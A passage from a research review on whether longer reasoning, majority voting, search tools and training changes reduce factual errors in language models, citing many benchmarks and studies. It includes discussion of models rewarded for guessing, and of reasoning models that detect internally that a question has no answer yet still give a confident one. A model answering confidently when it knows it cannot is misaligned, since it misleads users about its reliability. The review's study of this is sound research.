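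Gekhman and colleagues also calculated how accuracy would change if a system could choose which reasoning to use. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy would rise from 27.9% to 30.2% if the system used only reasoning that stated facts, and to 31.3% if all those facts also had to be true. On EntityQuestions, it would rise from 56.9% to 58.4% and 59.8%, respectively. Requiring the facts to be true adds only 1.1 and 1.4 points, and checking them requires web searches that a closed-book model could not run.

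Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to state something false. If each fact had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false fact would be 41% with five facts and 88% with 20. This may help explain why errors increase with length, but the audit did not vary length. A false fact among 20 may also do less harm than one among five.

### When more computation reduces errors

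Two of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested made fewer errors when they reasoned for longer, but neither improved mainly through better recall. Grok-3 mini's hallucination ratio fell by 4.4 points on SimpleQA and 8 on FACTS Parametric. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's fell by over 12 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning grew from 530 tokens to 1,580. Of the SimpleQA questions that each model stopped answering wrongly, Grok-3 mini abstained on 93% and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 89%. Even then, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gave more wrong answers than Qwen3-8B.

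Switching reasoning on often reduces errors too. GPT-5 mini got 82.4% of SimpleQA questions wrong without reasoning and 40.6% wrong at low effort. About five-sixths of this drop came from more abstentions and the rest from more right answers. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 77% to 30%, entirely because it declined more questions. But wrong answers rose by 19 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9 points in Claude Sonnet 4.

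GPT-5 is the clearest case of improvement. With reasoning on, it answered more SimpleQA questions and still got fewer wrong, 14.9% instead of 24.5%. When reasoning effort was then raised to high, it gave about as many wrong answers as it had without reasoning, but more than twice as many right ones.

Taking a majority vote over several sampled answers reduces errors more dependably than longer reasoning. Zhao and colleagues compared one sample with a vote over 15 in five models, and voting lowered the hallucination ratio in all of them, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5 mini and over 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy barely changed, except in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 4 points on SimpleQA.

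Abstention again accounts for most of the improvement. Among the SimpleQA questions where voting removed an error, GPT-5 mini abstained on 74% and Qwen3-8B on 97%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 56% on SimpleQA and only 33% on FACTS Parametric, so voting also recovered some right answers.

Voting probably favors abstention because the votes for guesses are split among different answers. Suppose a model is asked who won an award. In 15 attempts, it answers "I don't know" six times and gives nine different wrong names. A single attempt would be wrong 60% of the time, but "I don't know" wins the vote. If the model keeps making the same wrong guess, however, voting will select that guess.

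For reasoning tasks, *Does Thinking More Always Help?* also finds that a majority vote over several shorter attempts is more accurate than one extended attempt with the same budget, by up to 20%. As the extended reasoning grew longer, its accuracy rose at first and then declined.

Longer reasoning can greatly reduce errors when a model knows the facts and has to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asks models to choose between two scientists, and separately checks whether they know the relevant fact about each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew both facts, it chose wrongly 19% of the time at low effort and 2.6% at high effort. When it knew only one, its error rate fell from 40% to 28%. The cases where it knew neither were too few to show whether more effort helped or hurt.

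Longer reasoning does not increase false statements in every kind of task. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on a simulated grid where researchers can check every statement against the grid's true state. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 7.2% with no reasoning to 8.1% at maximum effort, largely because it did worse on questions about cause and effect.

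### Rewards for guessing

Models may guess because developers train and grade them in ways that favor guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student facing a hard exam question. If a wrong answer and a blank both score 0, even an unlikely guess can only help. Most benchmarks score answers this way, so developers who want high scores have a reason to train models to answer everything. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the same reason for penalizing wrong answers in AA-Omniscience.

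Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main existing benchmarks treat uncertainty. They expect this to help more than adding hallucination tests, because even with new tests, developers would still optimize for the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards.

Reinforcement learning often rewards answers in the same way. This explains why a model might guess, but not why it would guess more after reasoning for longer. One possible reason is that reasoning models learn largely from mathematics and programming problems that have an answer, so they are often rewarded for continuing to work and never for giving up. A model that learned this habit would keep searching on factual questions too, until it had some answer to give.

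Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain. Their benchmark, *AbstentionBench*, has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't stated. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so each pair shared the same underlying knowledge. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science questions.

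Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget of one of these models, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse. A second open-weight model showed a similar pattern, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results across its effort levels. The models often expressed doubt during their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally when a problem has no solution but often don't state this.

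Most of these questions lack an answer because of a missing detail, a false premise or an unresolved issue. A question about the Rosenblatt Award does have an answer, but the model may not have stored it, so to know when to abstain, the model has to judge whether it remembers the answer. Poor abstention on unanswerable questions is some evidence that models also abstain poorly when they don't remember a fact, but doesn't demonstrate it.

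Research is divided on how reasoning training affects factual accuracy, and Yao and colleagues found that the effect depends on the training method. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained first on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, answered 28.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek V3. Three other models with both stages also improved. Models with only one stage usually got worse. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

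These figures measure accuracy, so a wrong guess and an abstention count the same. Some of the losses came from models getting stuck in repetition or giving an answer that did not match their reasoning. Yao and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that o3 hallucinated more than the earlier o1, even though o3 was better at reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports sharp increases in hallucination on three benchmarks after reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. It suggests the cause is a reward that depends only on the final answer, not on whether the statements leading to it are true. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) finds that training on mathematics alone also increased errors when models had to decide which software tools to use. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the effect of complete training pipelines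 as disputed.

However, a later survey, *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), reviewed 58 sources on this question and found no comparison that established, under matched conditions, that a change improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable. Reasoning training often changes a model's data, answer format and how readily it answers all at once, so it is hard to attribute extra errors to better reasoning. The incentive to guess is clear, but it is uncertain how much it contributes to the increase in errors with longer reasoning.

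Changing the reward can reduce errors without shortening the reasoning. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) measures how often a chemistry model fabricates claims in its reasoning at successive stages of training. After training on examples, 22.1% of the claims were fabricated. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer barely changed the rate, which was then 22.6%. When the reward also depended on whether the claims were well founded, the rate fell to 4.3%, with reasoning of about the same length.

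Developers can also reward a model for stopping. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to notice that a question lacked necessary information, but kept reasoning anyway. The researchers trained four small models with a penalty for reasoning after they had settled whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models could still answer answerable questions.

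### How often current models guess

The latest models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. On the same version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis lists 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, yet it still guesses on most of the questions it misses.

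A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is useful. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

For every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and had a Net Score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's Net Score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

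Gemini 4 Carbon achieved this at high effort, so a model can reason at length and still abstain when it doesn't know. Determining whether the reasoning made it more or less willing to guess would require its results at lower effort settings.

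## Questions that need both facts and several steps

Professional questions usually require a model to recall several facts and then work something out from them. Reasoning can help with both, so how much it helps depends on which one the model has trouble with. For example, the FRAMES question about Pink Floyd and Picasso requires a model to connect Picasso's death in 1973 with Pink Floyd's release of *The Dark Side of the Moon* that same year. A model may have stored both facts and still fail to name the album if it has to answer immediately.

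### Why it helps to write down the year

To answer immediately, the model has to find the year and then use it to find the album within one forward pass. Information moves only upward through the layers, so if the lower layers hold the link from 1973 to the album and the model doesn't find the year until a higher layer, it can't use that link in that pass. If the model first writes "1973", the year becomes part of the text. The next pass starts with the year at the bottom layer and only has to find the album.

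Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested such questions with invented facts, so the answers could not have been in the models' earlier training data. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained GPT-4o and three smaller models on 693 such pairs of facts, and for 450 they also included the combined question and its answer. They tested the models on the other 243, asking, for instance, in which city Russ's spouse was born. The models could recall the separate facts and did well when they could write the spouse's name first, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

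Layer order can't be the whole explanation. If a model spread its facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy would be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B to store the marriages in lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, but this didn't help. They suspect the model retrieves "Hay" in a form suited to outputting the word but wrong for looking up another fact about Hay.

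*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea with a small model trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact, but its training combined only some of them into two-hop questions. It could then answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact was among those combined in training. When it failed, the lower layers still found the linking entity, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a retrieved entity into an output. The failures largely disappeared when the lower and upper halves of the model shared weights and the text went through them twice. Writing "1973" has a similar effect because it sends the result back through the layers that look up facts.

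Even a question about a single fact can require a written step. In experiments from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could retrieve a stored attribute but did poorly at classifying it as odd or even, or at comparing two people's attributes, unless they wrote out the steps in both training and use. The models almost always failed to identify a person from an attribute, whatever the prompt. The Pink Floyd question may involve this reversal problem, since an article about an album usually gives the title before the year. If so, a model with room to write can list the band's albums and check their dates.

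### Answering without written steps

Models can sometimes combine facts immediately. When Balesni and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on questions that combined an invented fact with a real one, it answered about 20% correctly. The model knew only about 65% of the real facts, so even perfect combination would have scored about 65%. When both facts were invented, accuracy also rose above chance if they appeared in the same training document.

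A model may therefore get the Pink Floyd question right without combining facts. If its training text included a page about the events of 1973, it could have linked Picasso's death directly to the album. To guard against this, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

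Newer models do much better. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), tested models on questions that join unrelated facts, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" Models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, which leaves a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores.

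Those scores include help from filler, in this case counting from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop ones. Filler can't carry a result back to the bottom layer, so it probably helps by making each lookup more reliable.

Greenblatt also put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the tables and the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop ones. Models of this kind seem to struggle mainly with retrieving one fact after another from their weights. Smaller models can fail even when given the facts. In the November 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same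 year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the other people. The best models were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Reasoning on FRAMES

If writing helps a model combine facts, turning on reasoning should help more with multi-hop questions than with single-hop ones. Zhao and colleagues tested the same six models on all 824 FRAMES questions and on SimpleQA, again without search. The last column gives the SimpleQA gain for comparison.

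| Model | FRAMES accuracy, off → on | Questions answered, off → on | Share of answers that were right, off → on | Gain on FRAMES (points) | Gain on SimpleQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6% → 64.9% | 25% → 80% | 58% → 81% | 50.3 | 21.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 22.0% → 47.1% | 84% → 78% | 26% → 60% | 25.1 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 32.8% | 42% → 59% | 40% → 56% | 15.9 | 9.8 |
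| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.4% → 52.8% | 92% → 90% | 55% → 59% | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3% → 17.0% | 73% → 54% | 11% → 31% | 8.7 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.6% → 18.3% | 46% → 52% | 19% → 35% | 9.7 | −0.6 |

GPT-5's gain of 50 points overstates how much better it became at working out answers, because it declined 75% of the questions at minimal reasoning effort. With reasoning on, it answered 55 more questions per hundred, which would have added 32 points if those answers had been right as often as its earlier ones. But it may have declined so often because it couldn't reason through the steps. A model told to answer only when sure should decline if it can't combine two facts immediately.

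The evidence from GPT-5 mini is cleaner because its prompt didn't ask it to abstain. With reasoning on, it answered slightly fewer questions but more than doubled its accuracy. Reasoning also doubled the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models on FRAMES, although it hadn't improved their accuracy on SimpleQA. These models had probably stored many of the facts needed for FRAMES but few of those needed for SimpleQA.

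Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from reasoning, but it already got half the questions right with reasoning off. The prompt asked for the answer on its own line, so the model could still write some steps above it. If it did, it used written reasoning in both settings, though of different kinds.

Further reasoning added much less on FRAMES too. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-20B gained 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort and nothing more at high effort, even though their reasoning more than doubled in length. The Gemini 2.5 models gained more than they had on SimpleQA, mainly because FRAMES questions need more reasoning and the smallest budgets again cut it off. Writing down a year and looking up an album take only a few sentences, so it makes sense that most of the benefit comes early.

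### When one of the facts is missing

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong et al., 2026) measures how the benefit of reasoning depends on what a model knows. Its test has 967 four-hop questions, each with four possible answers. In one, the model must identify the political party that was founded N years before 1968 in the home country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*, where N is the number of three-member committees that seven people can form. The model has to recall that Bernard Shaw wrote the play and was Irish, calculate that N is 35, and find the Irish party founded in 1933, Fine Gael.

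Gu and colleagues also asked about each step separately and grouped the questions by how many steps the models got wrong. When the models got all four steps right, they answered about 60% of the full questions correctly without written reasoning, and reasoning added 21.9 points. The gain shrank with each additional wrong step, and when three were wrong, reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

The grouping is imperfect because a model can get one step in four right by guessing, and a wrong step may be a calculation error, since every question includes some mathematics. Still, a fall from 22 points to zero is what we would expect if reasoning can combine facts but can't replace missing ones.

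Reasoning also made each step more reliable. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 85–87% to 93–96% on the first three steps, and from 66% to 80% on the last. If errors on different steps were independent, GPT-5.4 would get all four right on 42% of the questions without reasoning and on 66% with it. Because a correct answer depends on every step, a modest improvement in recalling each fact can produce a large gain, and failing to recall one fact can make the whole answer wrong.

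### Longer reasoning or better training?

*Follow the Path* (2025) supports a narrower claim than its first version, *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models*. The first version reported gains of 2% to 8% from more computation and larger token budgets, which appeared to show that longer reasoning itself improves factual answers. For the study, Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas trained eight models, with 360 million to 32 billion parameters, on about 3,900 examples of reasoning that larger models had written with the help of a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

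The main result, a gain of 6 to 14 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, was measured by pass@16, so it doesn't show that a single longer attempt would do better. In single attempts, the smallest models gained most. On ComplexWebQuestions, a multi-hop benchmark, the training raised a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 13.5% to 20.9% and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 42.8% to 47.7%. On SimpleQA, the larger model's score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%.

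All eight models improved on ComplexWebQuestions, but their training examples came from another part of the same dataset, so they may have improved partly by learning what its answers look like. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas also report larger gains on SimpleQA questions that need three or more hops. But they put any question without hop data in this group, so it may include many simple ones. None of these comparisons varies only how long a single model reasons.

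### Medical questions

Medical exam questions combine recall with several steps of inference, and some models benefit from fairly long reasoning on them. *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then tested them with different thinking budgets. Accuracy rose with the budget up to about 4,000 tokens, then leveled off or fell.

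A budget is an upper limit, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the few hundred tokens that models actually use before single-fact recall levels off. The figure may also depend on how Huang and colleagues trained the models. Most training examples had about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and few had more than 3,000, so the models had little practice with longer reasoning.

Huang and colleagues attribute the limit to missing knowledge. In one example, a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 questions, had not learned that the anterior ethmoidal artery belongs to the internal carotid system, and it got the answer wrong. A model of the same size trained on 23,000 questions and a 32-billion-parameter model had both learned this fact, and they solved the problem with less reasoning.

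Forcing the models to continue with "Wait" helped little and sometimes made their answers worse. On a question about a girl whose kidneys had fused at their lower ends, the model first correctly named the inferior mesenteric artery as the structure that would stop them from rising into place. After a forced "Wait", it recalled something false and changed its answer.

These cases illustrate the explanation but can't establish how often it applies. The average scores are consistent with it. After training on the same 1,000 questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.8% and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.2%. Training the smaller model on 23,000 questions raised its score only to 60.3%. The larger model presumably knows more medicine, but it may also reason better, and we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

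### Scientific questions

SciKnowEval is a benchmark of scientific knowledge. Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Scientific Knowledge Evaluation on SciKnowEval*, gives scores for six models at two effort levels.

| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52.1% | 51.9% |
| o3-mini | 49.0% | 51.9% |
| o4-mini | 49.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.6% | 43.3% |

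High effort added 0.9 points on average. The figures probably come from *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues tested the same models at low and high effort in August 2025. Their ten benchmarks included SciKnowEval, and they kept only the parts of each that seemed to require both specialist knowledge and several steps. If the leaderboard uses their scores, accuracy barely rose even on questions selected for needing reasoning.

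Across all ten benchmarks, o3-mini gained 6.8 points from low to high effort and GPT-5 gained 3.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.4 with more than ten times the thinking budget. Questions involving mathematics benefited more than others.

Individual questions differ widely from these averages. Li, Liu and colleagues collected the 1,260 questions (8% of the total) that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. On this subset, GPT-5 gained 12.2 points from higher effort. They hadn't used GPT-5 to choose the questions, so its gain can't simply come from selecting questions it had answered correctly by luck. In one typical problem, the model must calculate how much oxygen 49 grams of potassium chlorate releases, identify a metal as aluminum, and work out the amount of metal. A question outside the subset asks which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and a model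 can answer it by recalling the properties of each.

### How to tell whether a task is knowledge-bound

A task is knowledge-bound for a model if most of the model's errors come from facts it lacks or can't recall. The simplest check is to ask for each fact separately. Suppose a model correctly gives the year Picasso died and the album Pink Floyd released in 1973, but can't name the album Pink Floyd released in the year Picasso died. The model is failing to combine the facts, and writing out a few steps will probably be enough to fix that. If it can't give the year even with reasoning, longer reasoning about the combined question is unlikely to help.

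Another check is to supply the facts and see whether the score rises. Li, Liu and colleagues extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, checked a sample to make sure the facts didn't give away the answers, and added them to smaller models' prompts. The table shows the results on GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

| Model | Without the facts | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 47.2% |
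| The same model trained to reason | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 43.6% |
| The same model trained to reason | 39.4% | 54.7% |

Giving each original model the facts helped more than training it to reason, and doing both helped most. These models' GPQA scores are therefore partly limited by what they know, although developers often use the benchmark to demonstrate reasoning.

Adding relevant facts to a prompt can raise a model's score even if the model could already recall them, because the list also shows which facts matter. Li, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B facts from the reasoning of a version trained only on mathematics. The original model could already answer 82% of questions about these facts, the same share as the trained version. Adding them to the prompt still raised its score on MMLU-Pro, another exam-style benchmark, from 59.0% to 63.7%. The model could recall most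 of the facts but hadn't done so when they were relevant. Asking for each fact separately helps to distinguish this problem from missing knowledge.

Raising the reasoning effort is a less reliable check, because the score can stay flat for reasons other than missing facts. The model may already have taken all the necessary steps at low effort, or it may keep making the same mistake.

Most exams mix recall questions with reasoning questions, so an exam's name doesn't show which kind a given question is. Researchers have trained classifiers to label each question as mainly recall or mainly reasoning, but as Li, Liu and colleagues point out, these labels don't depend on what the model being tested knows. For example, the question about the ethmoidal artery was knowledge-bound for one of Huang and colleagues' models and easy for the other two.

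## Search, documents and updates as sources of new knowledge

A model's weights usually stay fixed once training ends, so its reasoning is limited by what it learned in training unless it receives new information from outside. A search engine, a document in the prompt or further training can each supply a fact that the weights lack. These sources differ greatly in how much computation they take when a user asks a question.

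### How a search loop works

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool while it works on a question. *Argus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop. At each step, the model writes a short thought and then takes one of three actions: it sends a query to a search engine and receives ten results, visits a page and receives a summary of its contents, or gives its final answer, which ends the loop. The software adds whatever the tool returns to the model's text, which becomes the input for the next step.

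*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on questions that need many such steps. In one, the agent must name a 1980s animated film from two clues. A 2023 article analyzes the film's allegorical theme, and the article's author shares a name with a winner of the AIA Henry Adams Medal. An agent might first search for lists of medal winners. It needs the names from those results to write its next queries, which could combine each name with "animated film" and "allegory". It could then open the most promising article.

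Each step takes computation because the model has to write the query and then process the results, which are often much longer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next, so the text keeps growing. Reusing earlier computation reduces the work needed to process the old text again but doesn't eliminate it.

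A search agent may therefore use as many tokens as a model that reasons for a long time without tools, but some of the agent's tokens come from pages that people wrote. If one of those pages names the film, the transcript contains information about the answer that did not come from the model's weights.

### More computation, with and without search

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions at different levels of reasoning, with and without a search tool. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve accuracy, and wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points.

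When longer reasoning reduced errors on closed-book questions, it was usually because the model abstained more often. With search, GPT-5 mini abstained slightly less, on 39% of the questions instead of 42%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 71% to 87%. The test covers one model, and with 200 questions each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, but the contrast between the two settings is large.

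With more effort, a search agent may find more evidence or reason more about the evidence it has. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gain comes from finding more evidence. Their benchmark has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and human annotators verified which documents contain the evidence for each question. They ran OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models at three effort levels with the same search tool.

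| Model | Effort | Searches per question | Evidence documents found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | low | 1.9 | 17% | 13.4% |
| | medium | 13.6 | 41% | 29.9% |
| | high | 23.9 | 49% | 34.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | low | 2.2 | 23% | 24.9% |
| | medium | 9.6 | 43% | 37.6% |
| | high | 18.4 | 53% | 42.9% |

With search, raising reasoning effort from low to high added 21 points to GPT-OSS-20B's score, compared with only 1.4 points on the closed-book questions of AA-Omniscience. Most of the 21-point gain came between low and medium effort, so search has diminishing returns too.

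The quality of the search tool also matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tool that matches words with one that compares meanings, GPT-5 improved its accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% and made slightly fewer searches. The better tool is a model with 8 billion parameters, so it also uses some computation.

### Documents in the prompt

Chen and colleagues also tested models without search by putting all the evidence documents for each question in the prompt. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before it answers, got 93.5% of the questions right. When it had to find the evidence itself, it got 35.4% with the better search tool and 14.6% with the weaker one. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% with the documents and 10.4% with the better tool. These questions are hard mainly because the evidence is hard to find, and a model that already has it needs little or no reasoning.

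The model still has to process the documents. A question has about six evidence documents on average, and documents in the collection are typically about 5,200 words long, so the evidence for one question could easily run to 30,000 words. For 50 of the questions, the evidence was too long for Qwen3-32B to process. The experiment also leaves out the work of choosing the documents, which took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours. A user can do this work for the model by pasting in the right page, but needs a search agent if they don't know which page that is.

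### Search budgets in 2026

OpenRouter is a company that gives developers access to many models and search engines. Its *BrowseComp* (2026) tests how much the same model improves when the maximum number of search turns is raised, using the OpenAI benchmark from which Chen and colleagues took their questions. The table gives accuracy and cost per question for three models that used Perplexity's search engine.

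| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% ($0.14) | 66.5% ($0.51) | 89.0% ($0.99) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% ($0.20) | 65.2% ($0.29) | 82.4% ($0.50) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% ($0.017) | 57.0% ($0.037) | 74.0% ($0.099) |

All three models were still improving between 5 and 25 turns. The number of turns also changed their ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 10 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 with one turn and almost 7 behind with 25. A cheap model can beat an expensive one if it is allowed many more searches. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 77.0% with 25 turns at 7.6 cents per question, which was higher than Claude Opus 5's score with five turns at 51 cents.

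These figures are approximate. OpenRouter ran some configurations on about 100 questions and others on more than 1,000, and price is only a rough measure of computation. The benchmark's questions are also designed to be too hard to answer with a single search, so a large budget helps more on them than on ordinary questions. One search would probably be enough to find out who received the Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

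Accuracy keeps rising, but slowly, as systems use far more tokens. Zhang and colleagues ran up to 64 search agents on the same question, while another model tracked the evidence and sent agents to look for what was missing. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 55.0% with 0.4 million tokens to 86.2% with 25.6 million. The underlying model has only 35 billion parameters, so it probably stores far fewer obscure facts than the largest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 93.6% for a team of ten agents, 3.1 points more than the best result for a single agent.

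A higher search limit does little for a model that stops searching early. Liu and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit from 10 searches to 100, but the model used only 14 on average, and its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 10.3% to 12.6%. When they kept the limit at 10 and told the model after each step how much of its budget remained, it scored 12.8%. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) also finds little gain from a higher limit in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to search. Allowing the model more turns than it had in training added at most 0.3 points.

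Comparisons between different agents are harder to interpret. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches, while GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest, 38.0%, with a median of 33. But *SciExplore* (2026) reports that systems that searched more did better on scientific questions. A skilled agent may need fewer searches, so experiments that vary one model's search budget are better evidence of what extra searching adds.

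### When a model searches instead of guessing

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, asked five commercial models 200 questions about news from November 2025, after the models' training had ended, and 200 general questions with widely known answers. Each question had four answers to choose from, plus the option "not enough information".

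GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of the 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it abstained 90 times and answered from memory 62 times. Its prompt limited searches to current information or obscure facts, which may have reduced how often it searched, but Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction. The researchers could not reliably tell when the other two models tested had searched.

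Wording explains part of this behavior. Over half of the news questions contained a hint such as a year or the word "recent", while only one of the general questions did. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model on the news questions by taking the share where it searched and answered correctly, then subtracting the share where it failed to act on its lack of knowledge, usually by not searching. For GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, this score was about 0.84 on questions with a hint and 0.57 on those without. When a question asks about an old but obscure fact, such as the winner of a 2010 award, nothing suggests that the answer is too recent for the model to know, so the model has to judge whether it remembers it.

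*AdaSearch* (2025) makes this judgment a separate step. Before answering or searching, the model reasons about whether its own knowledge is sufficient. Models can also search too much. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) examines searches that cannot help, such as those for answers nobody knows, and warns that irrelevant results can make a model less likely to abstain when it should.

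### Updating the weights

Developers can also put new facts into the weights, usually by releasing a new model. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tests resuming an existing model's training on text from after its cutoff, which avoids starting from scratch. The models learned new facts, most clearly OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 1B, while Llama models gained little. Five of the six models also improved on questions about the period before their cutoff, so the new training had not generally erased earlier knowledge.

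This kind of update takes a lot of computation, but the developer runs it before anyone asks a question. Afterward, the model can recall a new fact with as little reasoning as an old one, provided the training text repeated the new fact often enough.

Test-time training changes the model's weights while it is in use. Feng, Luo and colleagues (*In-Place Test-Time Training*, 2026) adjust one part of the model's feed-forward networks as it reads, training that part to predict the text's next tokens. The new information comes from the text, much as it does with a document in the prompt. The updates add computation during inference, and Feng and colleagues list inefficiency among the main obstacles to such methods.

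Research on this is growing quickly. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on it and describes the line between training and inference as dissolving. But researchers can easily mistake a temporary adjustment for lasting knowledge. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) argues that better prediction of the current text does not show that a model has learned anything from it. To show that, researchers have to remove the text and check whether the model can still recall the fact, including when they reword the question. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) also treats persistence as the defining feature, whether a system stores the information in its weights or in another writable memory.

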